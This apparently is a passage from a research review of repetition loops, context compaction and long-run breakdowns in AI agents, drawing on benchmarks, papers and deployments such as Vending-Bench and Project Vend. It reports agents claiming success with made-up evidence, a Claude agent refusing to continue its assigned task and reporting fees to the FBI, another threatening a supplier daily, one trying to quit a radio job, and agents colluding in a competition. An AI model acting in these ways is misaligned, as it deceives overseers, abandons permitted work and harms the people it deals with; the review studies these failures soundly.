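Truncation can therefore work poorly even when an agent can fetch data again. GPT-5.6 Luna could do so, but its truncated runs on hard tasks averaged 42.8 steps, compared with 24.4 with summaries and 14.4 with full history. In a test that required answers to eight questions, it could repeat any web search, but it got only 14.0% of the answers exactly right with truncation, compared with 37.2% with summaries. An agent that forgets its early answers while looking for the later ones may never have all eight in its context at once.

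Task length explains more of the pattern. On easy tasks, which need few steps, truncation did better than summaries for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, probably because the latest turns contained most of what mattered. On hard tasks, it did much worse than summaries for two of the models. The result of a gentler form of truncation on CodeGym is consistent with this. It kept 6 of 12 rounds, took effect in only 44% of runs, and had a loop rate of 37.0%.

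The quality of the summaries matters too. Kimi's summaries were apparently poor, since a better summary prompt from the same study raised its success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its result with full history. Comparing truncation with summaries therefore partly tests how well one prompt works with one model.

*SWE-Master* (2026) proposes summaries for software tasks, but notes that agents which discard their whole history have achieved leading results on BrowseComp, a set of hard web search questions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a reset, in which the agent starts again from the original question. A search agent that restarts loses time and clues but usually hasn't changed anything, whereas a coding agent finds its half-finished edits in the files and no record of why it made them.

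### Small budgets and large windows

The budgets in these experiments, from 1,400 to about 16,000 tokens, are far below those of many deployed agents. In the September study, Min and colleagues set their budgets to force two or three compactions per task. When GPT-5.6 Luna kept its full history, its context peaked at about 12,500 tokens on an average AppWorld task, so a harness that compacts at 100,000 tokens would not compact such a run.

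The loop rates can't be extrapolated to tasks long enough to fill a large window several times. On CodeGym, each doubling of the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate by 6 or 7 points. But a CodeGym transcript averages only about 24,000 tokens, so with a large enough budget compaction would stop and the rate would return to 29.0%.

An agent with a larger window has to recover from summarisation less often, but each summary must cover more work. The agent in the earlier example, with its 100,000-token threshold, works for 58 steps before its first summary, so that summary must cover 58 steps instead of a handful. A list of past calls also fits much more easily in a larger window. At 30 tokens per call, a list of 58 calls takes 1,740 tokens, which is 42% of a 4,096-token budget but less than 2% of a 100,000-token one.

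The record-removal result is more likely to carry over than the rates, because a model with no sign that it has made a call has one less reason not to repeat it, whatever the size of its window. A larger window would not necessarily stop an agent from repeating calls it can still see. In Qwen3-8B, the record of a call had less influence as more history built up after it, and a large window lets far more history accumulate before the next compaction.

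## Loops in benchmark traces: how common they are and what goes with them

Most of the experiments so far set up the conditions for repetition by planting errors or shrinking the context. Benchmark traces record agents' ordinary attempts at test tasks, so they are a better guide to how often loops occur. But they are weaker evidence about the effects of loops, because nobody controls which runs loop. Published figures range from none of an agent's actions to nearly all of its runs, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count loops.

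### Coding a trace after the fact

Researchers have four main ways to label what happened in a finished run. The CodeGym study applies an exact rule to the logged calls and results. *TIDE* uses a state graph to track whether the environment returns to an earlier state. Human annotators read the run and decide where it went wrong. A model judge does the same from written instructions, at much lower cost.

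Human and model labelers can disagree, so studies often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels for 1,794 runs by terminal agents, and two people then checked every failed run. The two people's kappa was 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label, though starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, compared labels on 40 runs and found a kappa of 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and a model judge. The 0.84 is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because the people often disagreed with each other.

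Loops also show up in the results only if the coders have a category for them. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in teams of cooperating models, has one called step repetition. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, based on more than 1,600 traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and found frequent tool repetition, abandoned plans and syntax errors. Wang and colleagues use seven categories, including planning errors and forgotten constraints, but none for loops. In one of their examples, a robot keeps dropping a block, and they classify this as a failure to notice the environment.

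These methods can miss a loop or its cause, as with the CodeGym agent that kept finding the same unvisited server. The exact rule flags two of its searches and *TIDE*'s rule would flag one, but neither identifies the missing action, which was to mark the server as visited. A human coder might label this run "forgot to update the record" and treat the repeated searches as a symptom. If the agent went on to solve the task, a study of failed runs would leave out the loop.

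### Five kinds of repetition in the same runs

Chen and colleagues counted five patterns in the same full-history runs of Qwen3-8B on CodeGym. For each pattern, they also calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in runs with the pattern divided by the odds in runs without it. A ratio above 1 means that runs with the pattern failed more often.

| Pattern | Runs with at least one | Share of actions | Odds ratio for failure |
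|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result (the strict loop) | 28.6% | 6.6% | 1.62 |
| Same tool, slightly different call or same result | 75.7% | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Result already in context from a different action | 52.3% | 21.1% | 0.69 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Switching to another argument and back within three calls | 3.3% | 0.4% | 3.10 |

Between 3% and 76% of these runs contain repetition, depending on how it is defined. The two most common patterns were more frequent in successful runs, probably because some tasks, such as checking neighbouring cells on a grid, take many similar calls. Repeating a call and getting a new result was more strongly associated with failure than the strict loop was, even though such a call adds information. The ratio of 3.10 is based on only about 30 runs.

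With full history, the strict loop's odds ratio corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 75% in looping runs and 65% in other runs, a modest gap for an agent that fails about two-thirds of the time anyway.

Web agents show a similar spread. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 34% of an agent's actions did not change the page's underlying structure, but it attributes only 10.4% of failures to repetition, defined as performing the same action more than three times. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of failures.

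### Loop ratios in five environments

*TIDE* reports loop ratios, the share of all actions spent in loops, for 17 models across five environments. Three are puzzles: stacking blocks in BlocksWorld, crossing a grid with holes in FrozenLake, and Sudoku. The other two are the simulated household ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop. The table gives the ratios for nine of the models.

| Model | Sudoku | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | WebShop | ALFWorld |
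|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.2% | 1.0% | 37.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 34.3% | 28.5% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
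| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family. Across the three pairs in the table and two sizes of GLM-4, the larger model had the lower ratio in 17 of 20 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were in FrozenLake, where Qwen3-30B without thinking and Llama-3.3-70B looped more than their smaller counterparts. *TIDE* overstates the decline with size by describing it as consistent.

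More looping sometimes accompanied higher success rates. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B looped more in BlocksWorld and Sudoku, but its success rate also rose, from 40% to 77% in BlocksWorld and from 29% to 55% in Sudoku. In FrozenLake, Qwen3-30B spent 37.7% of its actions in loops and solved 61% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B spent 5.4% in loops and solved 12%.

Within FrozenLake, *TIDE* found that tasks with more looping had lower scores in four models. Some of this association is built into the score, which measures speed as well as success. The score is the share of tasks solved by each step, averaged over all steps up to a limit, so an agent that loops for ten steps and then succeeds scores lower than one that succeeds immediately.

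Loop ratios can be far above zero for agents that operate a screen. *TIDE* also analysed existing logs from desktop and phone benchmarks. Loops made up 32.6% of the actions on AndroidWorld by Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model that reads images. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they made up 1.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld but 21.6% on WindowsAgentArena. For most agents on OSWorld, about half of the looped actions were clicks. An agent that misses a button sees an unchanged screen and may try the same spot again, so some of these loops probably come from poor aim rather than poor memory.

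### When past history lowered performance

*TIDE* compared agents that could see their whole run with agents that saw only the task and the current observation. In ALFWorld and WebShop, every model did better with the history, and most scored almost nothing without it. A household agent can't see inside a closed drawer, so it has to remember what it found there.

In the three puzzles, the agent sees everything it needs at each step. History lowered the score in 11 of 51 combinations of model and puzzle, seven of them in FrozenLake. Most of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, with 100 tasks. The clear exception was Phi-4-reasoning, an open thinking model, whose score fell by 21.9 points in FrozenLake and 11.7 in BlocksWorld. *TIDE* attributes such losses to redundant history acting as noise. The comparison can't show how much of the harm came from the agent's own mistakes and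 how much from extra text of any kind.

Most of the benefit of history came from the latest five turns. When four small, weaker models summarised their own runs, their scores fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and environment.

### Failure rates of looping runs

Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six models and found that looping runs failed more often for all six. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs.

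| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

These results appear to conflict with *TIDE*. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never looped in *TIDE*'s environments, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 34.3% of its CodeGym runs with summaries and 21.3% with full history. Results from ALFWorld suggest that different definitions of looping explain part of the difference. Qwen3-4B spent 0.3% of its ALFWorld actions in loops by *TIDE*'s measure, while Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B looped in 55.2% of runs. A household agent that checks a drawer, looks elsewhere and returns to the same drawer adds nothing to *TIDE*'s ratio, but Chen and colleagues' definition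 may count the whole run as looping after one such return.

The tasks and the contexts differ too. In BlocksWorld, the agent can see the current state by looking at the blocks, whereas the CodeGym agent has to keep its own record of which servers it has visited. All the failure rates in the table come from runs with small context budgets, which make loops more common in most models. The most extreme case was ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, where Qwen3-8B looped in 96.5% of compressed runs and solved 3.5% of tasks.

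### Web agents with long histories

A longer context might produce more loops. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on 56 tasks, each split into two dependent parts. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, and left the browser on the last unrelated page.

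GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the second parts without the unrelated tasks and 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The study's summary describes a fall from 40–50% to under 10%, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not of o4-mini, the only thinking model in the test.

Chung and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. The figures below combine all the context lengths they tested for each model. They tested Llama 4 only up to 75,000 tokens.

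| Model | Success | Looping at the step limit | Still making slow progress at the limit | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% |

The mix of endings showed no clear trend with context length, but it differed far more between models. o4-mini ended in a loop about two and a half times as often as Claude 3.7, but the two succeeded about equally often because Claude failed more often in other ways. The agents had instructions not to repeat their last action and to try to break out of loops, but they usually kept retrying until they ran out of steps.

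The study counts a run as looping only if it fails, so its loop counts can't show whether looping causes failure. A run in which the agent repeated a click five times and then recovered counts as a success. The inserted history was unrelated to the task, so the drop in performance doesn't measure the effect of an agent's own clutter.

Many agents had lost the task before they got stuck. GPT-4.1 never returned to the right website in 72% of runs, and the other models failed to return in 40% to 48%. Agents often carried on with the last inserted task instead, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a theme park map. Chung and colleagues found that failure to return to the right site was the most common outcome for three of the four models. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 studies, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) attribute the drop to loops and lost objectives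 rather than outright retrieval failure.

### Terminal agents: repetition after the mistake

Runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, offer better evidence about the order of events. Zhao and colleagues studied runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome and the step after which the agent never recovered.

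The median decisive error came at step 7 of a run that lasted 27 steps. The median run was beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro issued four commands in a row containing `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and each produced the same error because `sudo` was not installed. The first three commands all differed, so a rule that looks for exact repeats would not count them as a loop. The model took the error to mean that it lacked permission and eventually built the shared directory in the wrong place.

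The annotators also recorded what agents mostly did once a run was beyond recovery.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
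| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Repetition here mostly followed the mistake that decided the run, so it added to the cost of the run more than it caused the failure. The coding partly guarantees this, because the annotators looked for these behaviours only after the last point at which the agent might have recovered. If an agent repeated itself and then found the answer, its run is counted among the 610 successes. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. The agent responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

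In other classifications of terminal agents' failures, repetition is a smaller category or doesn't appear. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), 7.0% of failures involved repeatedly calling modules or options that don't exist, while 42.2% involved doing only part of the task. The largest category in *Meta-Task* (2026), at 47.3%, was the loss of task constraints through compaction. A trace alone can't establish that compaction was the cause, since the agent might have ignored the constraint even with the original text still in its context.

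### From getting stuck to stopping too soon

Loops used to be a more prominent cause of failure. Chen and colleagues recall that agents in AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark, ran out of steps mainly because they repeated earlier content. By 2026, the strongest models were failing in other ways.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to pick the main cause of each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading models failed mostly at verification, by stopping too soon or checking their work poorly. Weak checking alone accounted for 36% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus. For the study's own 32-billion-parameter model, execution accounted for 44% of failures and verification for 27%. This model more often got stuck repeating an operation or failed to make steady progress.

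This comparison covers only the main causes of failure, so it can miss loops in the strongest models' runs. A strong model may repeat a call, stop repeating it, and fail later for another reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate of 21.3% with full history suggests that the strongest models still loop.

Other recent studies that classify agent failures also report stopping early. *GTA* (2026) found it in 40% of a sample of 100 failed web tasks, though some agents also got trapped in navigation loops. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which lengthens the context while the agent works, one agent had to search a shop with more than 200 products. It read 100, found none that qualified and concluded that it had seen the whole catalogue. An agent that quits this early doesn't have much chance to repeat itself, so it scores well on any measure of looping.

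### Do loops cause the failures?

Task difficulty could produce a gap in failure rates as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's even if loops did no harm. Suppose 100 of 300 tasks are hard, and the agent loops on 70% of them. It fails 70% of hard tasks whether or not it loops. On the 200 easy tasks, it loops on 16% and fails 2%, again whether or not it loops. Then 102 of the 300 runs (34%) loop, and 49% of those fail, compared with 12% of the other 198. These hypothetical rates are close to the measured loop rate (34.3%) and failure rates (47.6% with loops and 11.7% without).

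Failure can also lead to loops. An agent that solves a task stops, while a failing one may continue to the step limit, which gives it more chances to repeat a call. With summaries, Qwen3-8B looped in 33.2% of runs that lasted 6 to 10 steps and 69.1% of runs that lasted 11 to 20. The number of steps an agent took is therefore a poor way to control for difficulty. Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so failed attempts don't increase it.

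Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether loops cause failure by training models to avoid repeats. The training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. If loops had caused the whole 17-point gap in its failure rates, success should have risen by about 9 points. On the 164 tasks where the trained model tended to answer quickly, both versions solved 30.1% of runs, but the untrained one took 13.0 steps on average and the trained one 2.7. For this model, loops mainly wasted time on tasks without changing the outcome.

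The result for Qwen3-14B was different. Its loop rate fell from 42.9% to 12.3%. By the same arithmetic, that should raise its success rate by about 7 points, and it rose by 7.2, from 45.1% to 52.3%. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose by 7.1 points. Loops may reduce success more when the model could otherwise have solved the task. But the training also nearly halved the length of Qwen3-14B's runs, so the gain could come partly from other changes in its behaviour. The trained 14B result is also from a single run of the benchmark.

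Comparing attempts with and without loops by the same agent at the same task would remove most of the effect of task difficulty. The coding runs that Srinivasan and colleagues examined include such repeated attempts. The comparison would need to count only loops that began before the decisive error, since a run that has already gone wrong has more time to repeat itself.

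## Long open-ended runs and deployed software

Few agent benchmarks last long enough to show what happens after days of work. Petersson (2026) compared the lengths of some well-known benchmarks in the talk *Vending-Bench*. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which puts agents in charge of simulated and real businesses. The company's own test, Vending-Bench 2, was listed at 2,000 turns, and every outside benchmark on the chart at 175 or fewer. Claude drew the chart and Petersson had not surveyed every benchmark, but the gap is large. Evidence about longer runs comes mainly from demonstrations that people watch closely and rarely repeat.

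### False goals in a Pokémon game

In 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the harness. The harness stored the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a written list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

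At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini followed the remakes' version and spent many hours looking for tea. This false belief came from the model's training rather than its context. But once a false belief had entered the goals and summaries, the agent read it again before every decision. In another case, the agent planned to walk into a house and out again to try to get a guard to move.

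The second copy of Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but Google's report names it as one cause of the fixations. The copy may have missed errors because it read the same polluted context. For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore its prior knowledge of the game. The model then avoided several of these errors, though the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge.

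According to the report, the agent also tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could accept more than a million. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and a hard stretch of the game could have caused both the repetition and the long history. A separate instance of the model, with a prompt specialised for finding paths, needed only one attempt to solve a maze of the kind that often trapped the main agent. This hints that the long history hurt the main agent, but the specialised prompt could also explain the success.

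Agents sometimes succeeded after a long series of failures. One was stuck on a sloping road because the harness pressed buttons too slowly for the character to leave one spot. It spent four hours trying to walk, dig or use an escape rope, then got out by flying to another town. After three hours, its log would have looked like a permanently stuck agent's.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much simpler job and much more time. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine, which had a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a helper agent when to restock. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but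 the agent could save notes outside the context.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. It sold nothing in its worst run. Every model had runs that went wrong, and most of these began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, before the goods arrived, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations.

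In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrote to a nonexistent support team and then announced it had closed the business. When the daily fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever a response contained no tool call, the harness sent the same instruction to continue, and the agent kept refusing. It gave what it called its final response at message 391, but the run continued to message 1,076.

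The other models broke down differently. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini described using its tools instead of calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had kept its money. It then threatened the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

The strict test for loops would miss much of this behavior because o3-mini made no tool calls to compare during its 1,300 messages, and Haiku reworded its threats.

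Recovery was possible but rare. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and wrote laments and stories about itself for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081, it reread an email and inferred from its date that the goods had arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson compared the date sales stopped with the date the 30,000-token context window filled for nine models. If agents break down because their context is full, the two dates should be close.

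| Model | Average day sales stopped | Average day the window filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation was only 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window had filled. Backlund and Petersson conclude that longer inputs can't be the only explanation. The models could also accept inputs of at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received.

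The correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across the other eight, it would be 0.81. Even that would be weak evidence that a full window causes failure, because the models used messages at different rates. A model that uses more messages per simulated day both fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer simulated days.

The comparison also tests only the amount of text in the context, not its content. Once the window is full, it stays at 30,000 tokens, but the share of failed attempts and mistaken conclusions can keep rising. By the end of the FBI run, the window probably held little except refusals and instructions to continue. The result is therefore evidence that length alone did not cause the breakdowns, but context pollution remains a possible cause.

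Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones. Either length or clutter could explain this, and results varied widely between runs. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund recalled that models crashing when their context windows were very full had been almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench. That is a stronger claim than the paper's data support. One of the hosts suggested that the repetition itself did harm, since the agent in the FBI run kept trying to quit and kept seeing the same charge.

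### Newer models last the year

Vending-Bench 2 is harder than the first version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, puts a run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with a context limit of 69,000 tokens and automatic trimming. Backlund told Latent Space that the models in the first version "crashed out earlier", while current ones "survive the full year all the time".

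This is the best evidence here that long runs don't inevitably cause severe breakdowns. However, the benchmark runs each model only five times, which is too few to measure a failure rate precisely. A model that completes all five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, although that becomes less plausible as more models also finish.

An agent can last the year and still run its business poorly. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 on Vending-Bench 2, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. In a competitive version, where agents can undercut each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in August 2026, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop for 365 days, tested eight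 models in 48 runs. The best configuration ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

An agent can earn little without losing track of its task. Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, and attributed this to Anthropic removing some training in business skills. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, states more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

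Vendors also publish accounts of long runs that went well. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, builds agents overnight with Claude Fable 5. Vendors have good reason to feature satisfied customers, so the account is evidence that such runs can succeed but not of how often they do.

### Real shops and radio stations

Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Andon Labs had a Claude agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices, using much of the code from Vending-Bench. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase was unprofitable because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up.

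Andon Labs then added a second agent as chief executive, with instructions to protect profits. The two agents often talked each other into the discounts that the new one was supposed to stop. Some nights they exchanged messages until morning, using up tokens, and their conversation drifted into capital letters, religious language and many emojis. Petersson suggested to Latent Space that their contexts had filled with each other's messages instead of outside information, so both went back to acting like the helpful assistants they were trained to be. If he is right, this is a clear case of context pollution, but his explanation is a guess from reading the logs.

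The two agents divided the work more sensibly in the second phase, but IntuitionLabs points out that this phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped.

Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each for six months, all with the same prompt and $20. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Grok broadcast the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, which would be about 40,000 times. It also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day and, over another 84-day stretch, in 99% of its broadcasts. The GPT station ran quietly throughout.

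Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its working conditions and tried to quit. Automated encouragement made it more defiant, and the instruction to continue had likewise failed to restart Sonnet's vending business. In both cases, the harness responded to a stuck agent by adding more of the same text to its context. Andon Labs has since moved the station to Claude Opus 4.7, which seems more stable.

An agent's record can also mislead it even if everything in it is true. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a GPT agent in charge. When the team asked the agent to justify the café's opening hours, it looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. Petersson presents this as an example of poor business judgment, but it also shows how an agent's earlier choices can limit the evidence in its record.

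### From single cases to rates

Petersson calls the main weakness of such deployments the "N = 1 problem". One radio station can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen or what caused it. The café's results seemed to improve when GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as manager, but Gemini had been in charge during the unusual publicity of the opening.

Unusual failures also attract more attention than ordinary runs. Backlund and Petersson's founding benchmark went almost unnoticed until someone else's tweet about it went viral, and the report to the FBI became its best-known result. That report came from one of five runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of which increased the business's value. A collection of well-known cases would make breakdowns seem far more common than they were.

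Other failures may go unnoticed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* explains that the company's network of machines was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. In the 2026 interview, Backlund described skimming the logs, with occasional help from models, and said the team was probably missing some things. Skimming makes it easy to miss repetition that wastes money without upsetting a customer.

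Andon Labs has begun to turn single incidents into repeatable tests. It copies a real agent's history up to a chosen moment, then simulates what follows many times. It did this with a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, running 25 trials per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

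Researchers could use the same method to measure loops by making several copies of a run just before its first repeated action and continuing them to see how often the agent repeats itself. Removing part of the history from the copies would test whether that history caused the repetition. Min and colleagues did something similar on short benchmark tasks, continuing runs from before and after a summary.

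### An agent that started its task again

Debugging a run can reveal more than watching it, because the engineer can change something and try again. In *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*, Denis Domanskii, an engineer at the software company JetBrains, describes debugging an agent built on Koog, the company's open-source framework. He gave the agent a task from SWE-bench Verified, a bug in how a program read fractions. The agent explored the code, wrote tests and tried fixes for about 100 messages. Then the harness compressed its history, and the agent started the task over.

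Koog compresses a history by prompting the model with questions about it, such as how the project is organised, what the agent has achieved and what remains to be done. The answers replace the old messages. Domanskii inspected these answers and found tool calls instead of facts. The model had responded to a question about the project's structure with a call to a planning tool, and the harness had saved that call as the summary, which left the agent with no useful record of its work.

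Domanskii first removed all the tools from the request, but the model still tried to call one. Using the summary request as the system prompt didn't work either. In one response, the model wrote a summary but put it inside a call to create a file. Domanskii concluded that about 100 messages of alternating tool calls and results had acted as examples, so the model continued the pattern despite the new instruction.

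The fix was to put the entire history into one message as quoted text, with labels around each call and result, and to ask for a summary in the system prompt. The model then produced one immediately. The history contained the same information in both versions, so its format must have mattered. This fits Arike and colleagues' finding that agents copied nonsense from their earlier turns. However, the JetBrains account covers one agent and doesn't give the model's name or the number of trials.

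The agent still explored the project from the beginning, though more efficiently. It had the facts but no indication that they came from its own earlier work. Domanskii added a message in the agent's name explaining that it had been working on the task, had compressed its memory and was ready to continue. The user then gave a short reply telling it to go on. After that, the agent resumed where it had left off.

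Domanskii thinks the message worked because models trust their own earlier statements more than other people's. The test can't confirm this, because the fix also added an explanation and a prompt to continue, and nobody tried the same explanation in a message from the user. There is stronger evidence that repeated work after compaction can come from either a summary that failed completely or a good summary that the agent doesn't recognise as a record of its own progress. These two faults need different repairs.

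### Unbounded loops in published code

A survey of source code avoids some of the bias in case reports, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub for code that could repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit. The scanner flagged 74 places, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of those scanned.

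| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 |
| Calling tools without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that trigger further messages | 7 |
| Other forms of delegation or feedback | 5 |

The first three patterns make up 47 of the 68 cases. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. If every plan fails, the requests never stop. An NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty response, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, identical requests would keep accumulating.

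The share of agents that get stuck could be higher or lower than 0.7%. Hou and colleagues examined the code without observing failures in use, and a project needed only one GitHub star to qualify, so some may have few users. But the scanner also missed some faults. The researchers found seven more when they checked extra warnings from two other methods on 264 of the projects. The survey also leaves out loops in agents that have a limit.

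All but three of the 68 cases could run up charges for model calls, and 19 could also fill the context window. A request that is too long for the window normally fails, which might stop the loop unless the code catches the error and tries again. The other 49 cases lack this accidental limit.

Loops that add to the context can still cost more than loops that don't. Suppose each call takes ten seconds. A retry loop that sends 3,000 tokens per call would make 3,600 calls in ten hours and process 10.8 million tokens. The agent in the earlier re-reading example, which adds 1,700 tokens at every step, would fill a million-token window in under two hours, after processing about 293 million tokens. Prompt caching would reduce the re-reading agent's bill. A limit of 50 steps would have stopped it at about 2.2 million tokens.

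## Detecting loops: rules, model judges and code analysis

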